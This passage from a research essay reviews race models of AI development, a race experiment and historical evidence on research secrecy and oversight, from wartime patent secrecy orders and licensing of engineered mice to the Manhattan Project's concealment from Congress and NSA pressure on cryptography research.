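He was less sure about the long run. A developer with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to use a slower but safer method. If developers share their source code and scientific results, the leads shrink, and by the time very powerful AI is within reach, nobody may have enough of a lead to slow down. In the 2013 model, with e at 1 and skills public, cutting the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the risk from 70% to 90%.

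Bostrom weighed this against the chance that openness would stop a small group from monopolising the technology. He also thought the answer might depend on whose welfare counts. People alive today might accept more risk to get the benefits in their lifetimes, while someone who gave equal weight to future generations would prefer to wait. He thought openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was probably good on either view.

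### Restraint that depends on being seen

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but doubted anyone could enforce such a deal. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes the deal hard.

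Writers often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual version in order to reject it. In that version, racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a country does best by racing whatever its rival does, so learning about the rival doesn't change its choice. In *Racing to Ruin*, this is true only when the danger is small compared with the profits. When the danger is large, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops and continue if its rival continues, so it becomes very important what the firm can see of its rival.

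In this model, two firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. Pushing the frontier further risks a disaster, which would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival stood still, because it knows that the other will see it stop and do the same.

When detection is slow, a firm that stops may lose years of profit before its rival notices. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until a disaster occurs, because neither can expect the other to respond in time.

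Faster detection doesn't always help. Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. A firm that can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to see. When the firms trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can therefore break an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once, though even faster monitoring restores it.

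### The lag between building a model and deploying it

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down and speed up again, and models a release gap directly. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A firm can race, or it can pace itself so that its deployed models never get ahead of safety research. When the leading deployed model is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

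A model stays internal for a fixed time L, and then the firm deploys it. Until then, the model is invisible to the rival, earns nothing, and creates no danger. A firm that secretly abandons an agreement to pace can therefore race for a time L before anyone finds out, by which point it has a lead of L(1 − g). The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up.

Suppose that racing raises a firm's profits by 60% a year, its rival's racing lowers them by 30% a year, and the discount rate is 40% a year (all continuous rates). Suppose also that safety research moves at half of top speed and that the danger does not depend on how far the leading model is ahead of safety research. Under these assumptions, the paper's equations give the longest lag at which two firms could keep to an agreement.

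| Disaster rate per year while ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | None |
| 0.16 | About 3 months |
| 0.20 | About 18 months |
| 0.25 | Nearly 4 years |
| 0.30 or more | Any |

At the low rates, the firms would rather race even if each could see everything the other was doing. At the high rates, each has enough reason to hold back whether or not it can spy on the other. Disclosure matters at the rates in between, where the lag that firms can tolerate is very sensitive to how dangerous they think the technology is. Even with a short lag, racing remains an equilibrium, so two firms that expect each other to race will do so however much they disclose.

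Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. This would work as it does in the model only if the rival learns what the evaluator saw. An evaluator who reported only to the company's board or to a regulator would not shorten the rival's delay in learning about the progress.

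The assumption that internal models earn nothing and endanger nobody until they are released conflicts most with concerns about internal deployment. A firm that used its unreleased models to speed up its own research, as Delaney and Acharya expected, could build a larger hidden lead than L(1 − g), which would make cheating more tempting than in the table. If a model could also cause a disaster inside the company, the danger would begin before the rival had seen anything to respond to. The lag is also fixed, so neither firm can lengthen it to hide its progress.

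### If every laboratory published at once

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers the sharing of methods and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Bostrom's. He models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing to spend on making models more capable. Earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research.

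Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. For N laboratories, the monthly figure is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. A body setting one pace for everybody would accept the month for r alone. The laboratories ask for more because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and because each hopes to take the prize from the others. With three laboratories and Gan's numbers, the figure is 8.3% a month when they race and 0.25% under a common rule.

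If every laboratory publishes each finding about capabilities immediately, they all work from one shared frontier. A laboratory that works faster then speeds up its rivals equally, so its odds of winning don't change. Its effort also moves the shared arrival date by only 1/N as much as if all N laboratories made the same effort. Its benefit from speed and the danger it adds fall in the same proportion, so it weighs the two as the whole industry would. The figure drops to r, and the laboratories slow to the pace of the common rule.

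In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories spend half their computing on capability research, take 18 months, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. At the shared pace, they spend 0.06%, take 69 months, and run a 6% risk. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes his numbers as illustrative. When he assumes a racing risk of 25% instead, the risk at the shared pace is 3.8%.

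Bostrom and Gan disagree less than it seems, because they assume different degrees of openness. In Bostrom's account, sharing brings developers close together, but each can still take the last step in private and win by skipping a safety measure. Gan assumes that no step is private. He lists three ways in which real releases fall short of full sharing: they are delayed, which restores a head start; laboratories keep some research to themselves; and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Partial openness may therefore bring the close race that Bostrom feared without the full sharing that would make it harmless.

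Gan also does not model the decision to publish. He shows how laboratories would behave if all of them disclosed everything, but a laboratory that withheld one useful finding would regain a lead and a reason to race. Someone would have to check that each laboratory had published everything. Measuring how much computing a laboratory uses for safety would not show this, as Gan notes, because it makes no findings public.

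### An experiment with an AI race

All these results depend on assumptions about how people respond to rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed people playing a race game for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as companies competing for "technological supremacy".

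In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. But a winner who had used Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

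Players in the experiment always saw their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so we can't tell from the results whether people take more risks when they know how close a rival is. Each player's risk-taking also endangered only that player, whereas in the race models a disaster hurts everybody.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups barely differed. Players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group, a standardised difference of 0.03. The rules may explain this, because a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe would win, with only a 10% risk of losing the money even in the 90% group.

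In the 10% group, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, and the standardised differences from the other two groups were fairly small (0.34 and 0.32). But the researchers added this group after seeing how the first players behaved. South Africans made up 69% of its players, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the groups differed in more than maximum risk.

A rival's last move predicted behaviour better. In exploratory analyses, players who had just seen a rival choose Unsafe had 1.8 to 2.4 times the odds of choosing it themselves, depending on which other factors the analysis included. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and chance could plausibly explain the difference (p = 0.057). That analysis may be too strict, since players who copy each other's Unsafe choices also make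 their pair more reckless.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, and those ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

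Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency between developers, among other measures, to relieve the pressure to match a rival's risks. Their players already had complete transparency and still chose Unsafe more than half the time. If people copy what they see, transparency should reduce risk-taking when the rival is careful and increase it when the rival is reckless.

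## Measured effects of funding and secrecy in other sciences

Race models show how disclosure could change what rivals do, but the size of any effect depends on numbers the modellers choose. Medicine, chemistry and genetics have long records of who paid for research, who kept it secret and who later built on it. Researchers have used these records to estimate some effects directly. The main difficulty is that people don't choose at random what to hide. Secret results are often more valuable than published ones, and scientists who agree to secrecy may differ from those who refuse it.

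### Academics with industry money

*Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), by David Blumenthal and colleagues, analysed survey replies from 2,167 life scientists at the American universities that received the most federal money for health research. About 20% had delayed publishing a result by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, and about 9% had refused to share results with other academics. The reasons for delay included applying for a patent, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of unwelcome findings.

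Blumenthal and colleagues found that scientists' commercialisation of their own research predicted publication delays much better than industry support did. After adjusting for other differences, scientists with industry research ties had 1.34 times the odds of having delayed a paper, and those commercialising their research had 3.15 times the odds. If 19% of scientists with neither tie had delayed a paper, these ratios would imply about 24% of those with industry ties and 43% of those commercialising their work.

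Neither ratio shows that money causes secrecy. In a group of 100 scientists, 20 might withhold results whoever paid them. If industry funds 50 of the group, including 15 of those 20, then 30% of the funded scientists withhold results, against 10% of the others, even though the money has changed nobody's behaviour. Companies also look for scientists whose findings have commercial value, and those scientists would have more to protect even without the funding.

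In *Delay and Secrecy*, Dirk Czarnitzki, Christoph Grimpe and Andrew Toole studied individual German academics. They were concerned about a broad shift from public to private funding of academic research. They allowed for the possibility that certain researchers seek outside sponsorship, and still concluded that industry sponsorship puts disclosure at risk.

That makes their study better evidence about funders than the American survey, but the correction is hard to get right. Ideally it would use something that affects a researcher's chance of sponsorship but is otherwise unrelated to secrecy. Working near many companies, for example, makes sponsorship easier to find, but it may also mean having colleagues who patent a lot. A funder that chose among equally good applicants by lottery would provide clearer evidence.

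### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

Governments sometimes impose secrecy on inventors, which removes the inventors' own preferences from the comparison. In July 1940, Congress let the US Patent Office order applicants to keep their inventions secret, and the office granted no patent while an order lasted. An inventor who disclosed anything risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and could not appeal. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, about one for every 25 applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) traced what happened to the inventions and the companies involved.

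Officials also selected inventions for secrecy based on their military relevance. Patent examiners sent anything related to national defence to a special office, where staff from four agencies reviewed it, and one agency's recommendation was enough for a secrecy order. A reviewer from the War Production Board said he asked whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the enemy could use the information. As a result, the secret inventions were unusually important. They eventually received about 2.5 more citations from later patents than unreviewed patents of the same class and year, compared with an average of 4.6 citations per patent. Because of this selection, a simple comparison would make secrecy appear to increase an invention's influence.

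Gross addressed this problem by using the programme's sudden end on 30 November 1945, when the government cancelled nearly all the remaining secrecy orders at once. By then, secret applications from 1940 had waited about two and a half years longer for a patent than others in their class, while those from 1945 had waited hardly any longer. If secrecy held back later inventors, the early secret patents should have done worse than the late ones, relative to other patents of their time. Gross left out patents from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because they stayed secret after the war.

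Across all patents, he found no detectable difference between long and short secrecy, but he did find one among companies and inventors outside the government's wartime research programme. Their secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had reviewed and left open, while those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. The difference of about 13 points is the study's main estimate of how much the longest secrecy reduced a patent's chance of being cited.

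The government's research contractors show no such pattern. Gross separated them because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with people the government trusted, especially military suppliers. Inventors who were given access may have kept improving the contractors' inventions. But contractors, unlike the other companies, also had a government customer, and the citation data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

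The damage to later research seems to have been temporary. Patents kept secret for less time received more citations from inventions filed three or four years after them, but this advantage faded among later inventions. Gross calls the missing work a lost generation. Secrecy mainly affected whether an invention received one or two citations, and he could not detect an effect on the chance of receiving many.

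Citations are an imperfect measure of follow-on work. They miss the earliest work because the Patent Office began printing them only in 1947. Examiners chose most of them, so a citation shows that two inventions were similar, but not that the second inventor had read about the first. Gross therefore also tracked words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Outside the contractors, new words from secret patents filed in 1940 spread less than those from open patents, but new words from secret patents filed in 1943 and 1944 spread more. Changes in what officials classified might still explain part of the pattern, though he found little sign that their standards had changed.

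### What companies did after an order

Gross also compared companies' patenting before and after the war. If one company received secrecy orders on half of its wartime applications in a field and another received them on a tenth, his estimates imply that the war lowered the first company's chance of patenting anything in that field in 1946–50 by 11 percentage points more than the second's. For companies with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, the difference was 27 points. Large companies and government contractors showed no clear effect. Overall, the retreat from affected fields lasted until at least 1960.

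Patent records can't show whether these companies stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents. Gross leans towards the first explanation because small companies reacted most, and earlier research on trade secrets suggests that large ones would have been more likely to switch to informal secrecy. If some companies did switch, the orders created more secrecy than officials had asked for. At a meeting in August 1945, officials themselves worried that a peacetime version of the policy would lead inventors to hide their work.

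Gross searched five Du Pont catalogues published between 1938 and 1956 to find out whether secrecy kept products off the market. Du Pont was the largest American chemical manufacturer and had received the most secrecy orders. He looked for 572 words or word stems that were new to chemical patents during the war. About 10% of those from unreviewed patents appeared in a typical catalogue, but almost none from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

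This evidence comes from one company, and Gross can't tell whether Du Pont was holding back its own inventions or selling fewer inventions made by others. Customers may also have found substitutes that worked just as well.

The orders appear to have kept technology out of public view. Until 1945, new words from secret patents were no more common than other new words in open patents or in the books Google has scanned, but their use then jumped. Because spies don't publish what they learn, neither source can show whether the orders achieved their purpose of keeping inventions from foreign governments.

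It is also unclear how much the country lost. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests the total loss may have been small, but Gross had no good comparison group for whole fields. The wartime policy was also far more intensive than its modern successor, under which the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015.

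Gross cites three newer studies, which examine easier access to patent documents (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021), faster publication of patents (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2019) and modern secrecy orders (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2020). Between them, they found that disclosure increased local patenting, citations or licensing. They support the findings of Gross's wartime study but are not replications of it. Some legal scholars remain sceptical that patents teach anyone much, because inventors can often get the same information elsewhere and patent applicants' lawyers have reasons to reveal as little as possible.

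### Opening access to laboratory mice

Cheaper access to a research tool can show the benefits of openness. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two methods of engineering mice, called Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted to use these mice had to buy expensive licences, send DuPont annual progress reports and give it claims on their later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, signed agreements with DuPont that removed these conditions for academics. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a researcher then needed only a one-page form and a small fee.

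*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used the agreements as a natural experiment. Scientists who create a new strain of mouse usually publish an article about it, and others cite that article when they use the strain. The sample contained 2,171 strains, and the agreements affected about a tenth of them. Most of the rest came from other methods, such as "knock-out" engineering, which deactivates a gene, and access to these did not change. Murray and colleagues measured how citations to the affected articles changed after the agreements and subtracted the change for the others, which removes any trend that both groups shared.

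Citations to the affected mice rose significantly, and most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not used those strains before. The new papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and had more keywords not previously linked to a given mouse. Normally, fewer new keywords appear as a strain ages and the same laboratories repeat similar work.

The two kinds of mice had faced different restrictions, which helps to show that the agreements caused the change. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get at all, and they gained citations mainly in basic research journals. Onco mice had been available, but researchers needed separate licences to move towards applications, and these mice gained citations mainly in applied journals. A general surge of interest in engineered mice would not easily explain why each increase came in the kind of research that had been restricted.

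However, the agreements changed the price, the paperwork and the legal risk at the same time. They also guaranteed a supply of mice through the Jackson Laboratory, a large non-profit repository. The study can't show which of these mattered most, so a policy that only lowered the price might achieve less.

Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016), in the published version of the study, found no decline in the creation of new strains, although openness might also have discouraged scientists from creating strains that others could now use so easily. But the scientists who made these strains were using existing methods. Murray and colleagues deliberately did not address how to pay for inventing such methods, though they suggest that public subsidies or buying out private patents could do it. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a company would fund such an invention if it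 expected to have to share it.

### Genes that Celera sequenced first

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing human genes, as NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* recounts. Celera held intellectual property over genes it had sequenced first until the public project sequenced them too, up to two years later. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared later work on these genes with that on genes that had always been public. She estimated that Celera's rights reduced later scientific research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

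The reduction in research continued after Celera's rights ended. But the estimate depends on the two groups of genes being otherwise alike. If the public project had reached the most promising genes first, scientists would have studied those genes more even if Celera had not restricted the others. Williams found reductions across a range of statistical comparisons, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

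In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications on human genes and found that, on average, the patents had no important effect on later research or products. Murray and Stern found a modest decline in citations to scientific papers after the discoveries in them were patented.

These findings can all be true because they concern different restrictions. A patent makes a gene's sequence public, and researchers can decide whether to risk infringing the patent, whereas Celera sold access to its data. How much harm a restriction does may therefore depend less on who owns the discovery than on whether others can see and use it without first making a deal with the owner.

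### From patents and mice to AI models

The most useful finding for AI is that much of the additional work on mice came from people who had not used the strains before, and whom DuPont would have had trouble identifying in advance. A developer that gives a model only to a few chosen partners may miss useful research for the same reason. The closest AI counterpart to a mouse is a model that anyone can download and modify, including its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Customers who can only send questions to a company's servers have much less freedom to experiment, so selling access to more of them might not be enough to bring the same gains.

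The evidence about funders is harder to apply to companies. The American and German academics worked in universities, where publishing is the norm, so their survey answers can suggest how far a sponsor draws them away from that norm. In a company, the employer decides what to publish, and replacing some of its investors' money with a public grant would not give its staff a professor's freedom to publish. A grant could require publication, but any increase in openness would then come from the requirement rather than the source of the money.

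Forced secrecy also differs from secrecy that a company chooses. Under a wartime order, a company could neither sell its invention nor stop competitors from developing something similar. It could still use the invention internally, but for many products, such as a chemical meant for other manufacturers, that was a poor substitute for sales. The wartime orders seem to have driven companies away from the affected fields. Secrecy might instead attract money to AI development, because an unreleased model can still speed up its developer's own research.

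All these studies treat follow-on research as a benefit, which for AI depends on what the research is for. If a published result helps outsiders find a model's faults, more follow-on work probably makes the technology safer, but if it helps a close rival catch up, the race models suggest that it could make both developers less careful. Citation counts include both kinds of work, so even a reliable estimate that secrecy reduces AI research by 25% would not show whether the secrecy was dangerous.

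The studies also don't measure what the owner of a secret gains from it while others lack it. The loss of a generation of radio patents mattered little once other inventors had caught up, but a company or government with exclusive access to an AI system, even briefly, might use it to gain money or power that it kept after everyone else had a similar system.

Researchers could still measure some of these effects in AI. If a developer released the weights of some older models but not of similar ones, researchers could compare later papers on the two groups, as Murray and colleagues did with mice, counting safety and capabilities papers separately. To learn what the developer gained from the unreleased models, they would need its internal records of how much its staff used them and for what.

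## Government programmes that were hidden from their overseers

The project that built the atomic bomb, a dispute over academic research on codes, and a data-mining programme that Congress closed in 2003 provide some evidence of what officials do when a legislator asks what a project is for. Patents and citations can show how secrecy affects later research, but they don't record how officials respond to such questions. CORONA and MKULTRA were mainly about what managers knew, while the overseers in these three cases are mostly legislators. The questions for these cases are who paid, who knew, what changed when an overseer intervened, and who controlled the result.

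### The atomic bomb in the Army's budget

Some proposals for government AI programmes take the Manhattan Project as a model. The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the Second World War, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Congress provided the money, but very few members knew it was for a bomb.

At first, officials funded the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had granted for broader purposes, such as the work of the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they feared that Germany was ahead, and they needed more than they could divert. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who reconstructed what they did next, describes it in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush met House leaders to ask for $800 million. They also wanted the leaders to discourage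 questions. One senator learned of a separate meeting for senators by phone an hour beforehand, and was told not to tell even his staff where he was going.

The money appeared under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates and found nobody who asked what the heading meant. She estimates that seven or eight legislators knew. The journalist Tim Weiner, whose book she cites, considers this item the start of the American "black budget", the secret spending that grew during the Cold War.

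Many more legislators knew that the project existed. In February 1945, Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told Stimson that it had become hard to get money from Congress while keeping the project secret (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). He and Marshall had mentioned the project in closed sessions with House appropriators, to explain why the Army's requests were so large. Members also heard about it from constituents, because the sites employed 120,000 people and were struggling to recruit more. Patterson had just told one subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, but had declined to answer several other questions.

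In 1943 Harry Truman led a Senate committee investigating war spending, which began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was to make plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had Secretary of War Henry Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility, according to OSTI's *Harry Truman*. Patterson adds that when the committee decided to visit Pasco, the War Department refused. Truman learned what the site was for only when he became president in April 1945.

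This resembles the bargain in Joseph and Poznansky's model, since the overseer didn't look and someone else accepted the blame. But Truman agreed for a simpler reason, which was that the country was at war and the secretary of war had told him the matter was a military secret.

Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan, was harder to deter. He sat on the House subcommittee for military appropriations and travelled to Army sites at his own expense, looking for waste. He noticed that nobody would let him into the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Patterson talked him out of a visit in early 1944, but a year later Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he didn't know the nature of the project either, and that its backers included highly qualified scientists and the country's most capable companies.

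Two friendlier congressmen at the meeting suggested showing Engel what the Army had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this to Stimson because a House debate was days away and he thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also proposed that congressional leaders choose four discreet colleagues to visit the two main sites. Edmondson found that Roosevelt approved a trip to Oak Ridge for Engel and a few others, which probably took place after Roosevelt's death. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, though Edmondson warns that Groves's accounts aren't always reliable.

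Engel's persistence won him a tour and the offer of some figures, mostly about the parts of the project that were ordinary construction. He had some power because the War Department kept running out of money. Each new request let appropriators ask questions, and officials had to offer something before the next vote. They would not have needed to offer Engel anything if the project had had enough money to finish.

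Soviet intelligence learned far more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, and that two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. The essay concludes that the project's leaders put avoiding political oversight at home ahead of preventing espionage. It also says the spies succeeded because several agencies shared responsibility for catching them and because a wartime project of this size couldn't be selective about whom it hired. Given these other causes, it doesn't follow that telling Congress more would have kept the design from the Soviet Union, though withholding information from Congress didn't do so either.

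Groves was still worried about Congress after the bombs fell. In August 1945 the government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bombs. One reason was that uncontrolled leaks might, in his words, "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress". Publishing first let officials decide what to leave out.

The Army kept the Manhattan Project for more than a year after the war, and the official history from its Office of the Chief of Military History calls this period a trusteeship. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. The commission took over at the start of 1947. Legislators therefore gained regular oversight of the bomb only after the president had used it. Secrecy continued under civilian control. Landau points out in *Primes, Codes and the National Security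 Agency* that the act set a precedent for treating even private research as "born classified".

### A discovery that GCHQ kept for itself

A mathematical idea is much easier to hide than a factory. GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, kept one such idea secret from 1970 until 1997.

At the time, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys was expensive for the armed forces. In 1969 the military asked James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, to look into the problem. He got the idea for a solution from a wartime Bell Telephone report. It described a system in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line and subtracted it afterwards, so that an eavesdropper heard only noise even though the caller had no secret. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*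 that he worked out in bed one night that something similar must be possible for written messages. He circulated a proof inside the agency in 1970.

Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a practical method of public-key encryption in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, multiplies them, and sends out the product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder. With primes of 5 and 7, N is 35, and the message "2" becomes 18. The recipient can use the two primes to work out that raising 18 to the fifth power and dividing by 7 leaves 2. An eavesdropper sees 35 and 18 but needs the primes to recover the message. The primes are easy to find when N is 35, but nobody knew a fast way to find them when N had a hundred digits.

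Academics made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976, along with a method that Malcolm Williamson had also found at GCHQ. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case.

GCHQ's researchers hid nothing from their managers. According to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), Ellis took his idea to his superiors, and the head of the organisation had experts check it. GCHQ kept the work secret from outsiders but gained surprisingly little by doing so. The computers of the early 1970s were too slow to run the method. Managers ruled out a patent because it would have revealed the work and because they doubted that anyone could patent an algorithm. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent, Williamson wanted to block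 them by publishing GCHQ's work, but his managers overruled him. By the early 1980s they were beginning to regret that decision. The company that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million in 1996.

Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 after hearing a rumour about the work, but Ellis told him only that "you people did much more with it than we did." GCHQ considered publishing in 1984, when it wanted to win customers outside the armed forces and the diplomatic service, but dropped the plan after a retired intelligence officer's memoir, *Spycatcher*, embarrassed the government. It began to release the papers in December 1997, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports.

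That may well be true. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* dates the first military device known to use public-key methods, an American secure telephone, to the 1980s, long after academics had published them. However, Ellis wrote his account on the condition that it would mention no specific applications, so GCHQ may have used the work in ways it still doesn't discuss.

### The NSA and the National Science Foundation's grants

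The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, couldn't order university mathematicians to keep quiet, but it could object to what other agencies funded. In 1975 a researcher with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked whether only the NSA was allowed to fund cryptography. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that NSF's lawyers found no basis for such a restriction. Two NSA officials visited NSF in 1977, and an NSF programme officer agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review, but said NSF would not accept a recommendation to refuse funding unless the NSA gave its reasons.

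An NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the organisers of a 1977 conference that papers on cryptography might break arms export law. The NSA denied any involvement, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. The researchers presented their papers anyway. The Patent Office then issued secrecy orders, the peacetime version of those Gross studied, on an encryption device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin and on a cheap voice scrambler by three engineers in Seattle.

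The NSA wanted the order on the scrambler, although an Army reviewer had advised against it, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The inventors made no progress through official channels, so they took their story to *Science*. Their senator complained to the secretary of commerce, and the Patent Office lifted the order the following month. It had already lifted Davida's order within months of similar public protests.

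Grants gave the NSA a less visible way to influence research. In the summer of 1980 its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said that the likely results would seriously damage national security if the researchers published them openly, and suggested that both men contact the NSA about support. According to Landau, NSF told Adleman that for "national security reasons" it could not fund his cryptography research, though it would pay for his work on number theory and chip design. Inman then called Adleman and offered him NSA money for the cryptography research.

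The offer was partly innocent, since NSF had little money and usually stepped aside when an agency with a practical interest wanted to pay for a project. But the NSA might have classified whatever Adleman found. Inman's letters are unusually direct evidence of an agency using a funding decision to control what a researcher could publish, because they combined a warning about publication with an offer of support.

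The New York Times reported the dispute on its front page in August 1980. In November, NSF announced that it would keep supporting cryptography. In December it approved Adleman's proposal, on the condition that he show NSF any results that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to similar terms for Rivest, who got his grant in September 1981 after the university negotiated different wording. The 1985 rule on open research did not yet exist.

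*Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide* (ianG, 2015) quotes an NSA document that described the government's funding of most serious academic work on cryptography as a "wedge" the agency had not yet driven with much force. This leverage was weak because many of the officials who administered the grants had come from universities themselves. If that is right, academics were partly protected from NSA pressure because the funding agencies employed people like them, and a change of staff could have altered that protection.

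Meanwhile, an NSF-funded group of academics and one NSA lawyer looked for a compromise. It considered making every author submit cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, but rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. In early 1981 it proposed a trial instead, in which both taking part and complying would be voluntary. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they sent them to a journal, and would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser would choose three.

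Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that officials could later make a voluntary system compulsory, and that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of other people's research. An NSF advisory panel called the system unnecessary and unprecedented. It also worried that if NSF's budget stayed tight, the NSA might come to dominate the field simply because it was the agency that could pay.

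By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. These figures are weak evidence of how much dangerous research there was, since authors who expected trouble could choose not to send their papers. The NSA itself complained that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. There is also little sign that the new rules discouraged academics. Landau reports that cryptography proposals to NSF grew by 10%, as fast as those in the rest of theoretical computer science, though she thought two years was too short to judge.

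The system also suited an unusual field. Only a few dozen people worked in it, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency reading the papers understood them. Wallerstein thought the government would find it far harder to assess individual papers in other sciences. Assessing them in machine learning, which has many thousands of papers, would be much harder still.

### Total Information Awareness

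In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, took on a programme called Total Information Awareness (TIA). Its researchers hoped to predict terrorist attacks by searching government databases and the personal records of people in the United States. The programme was public and caused an outcry. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness, but by July 2003 both chambers of Congress wanted to restrict it.

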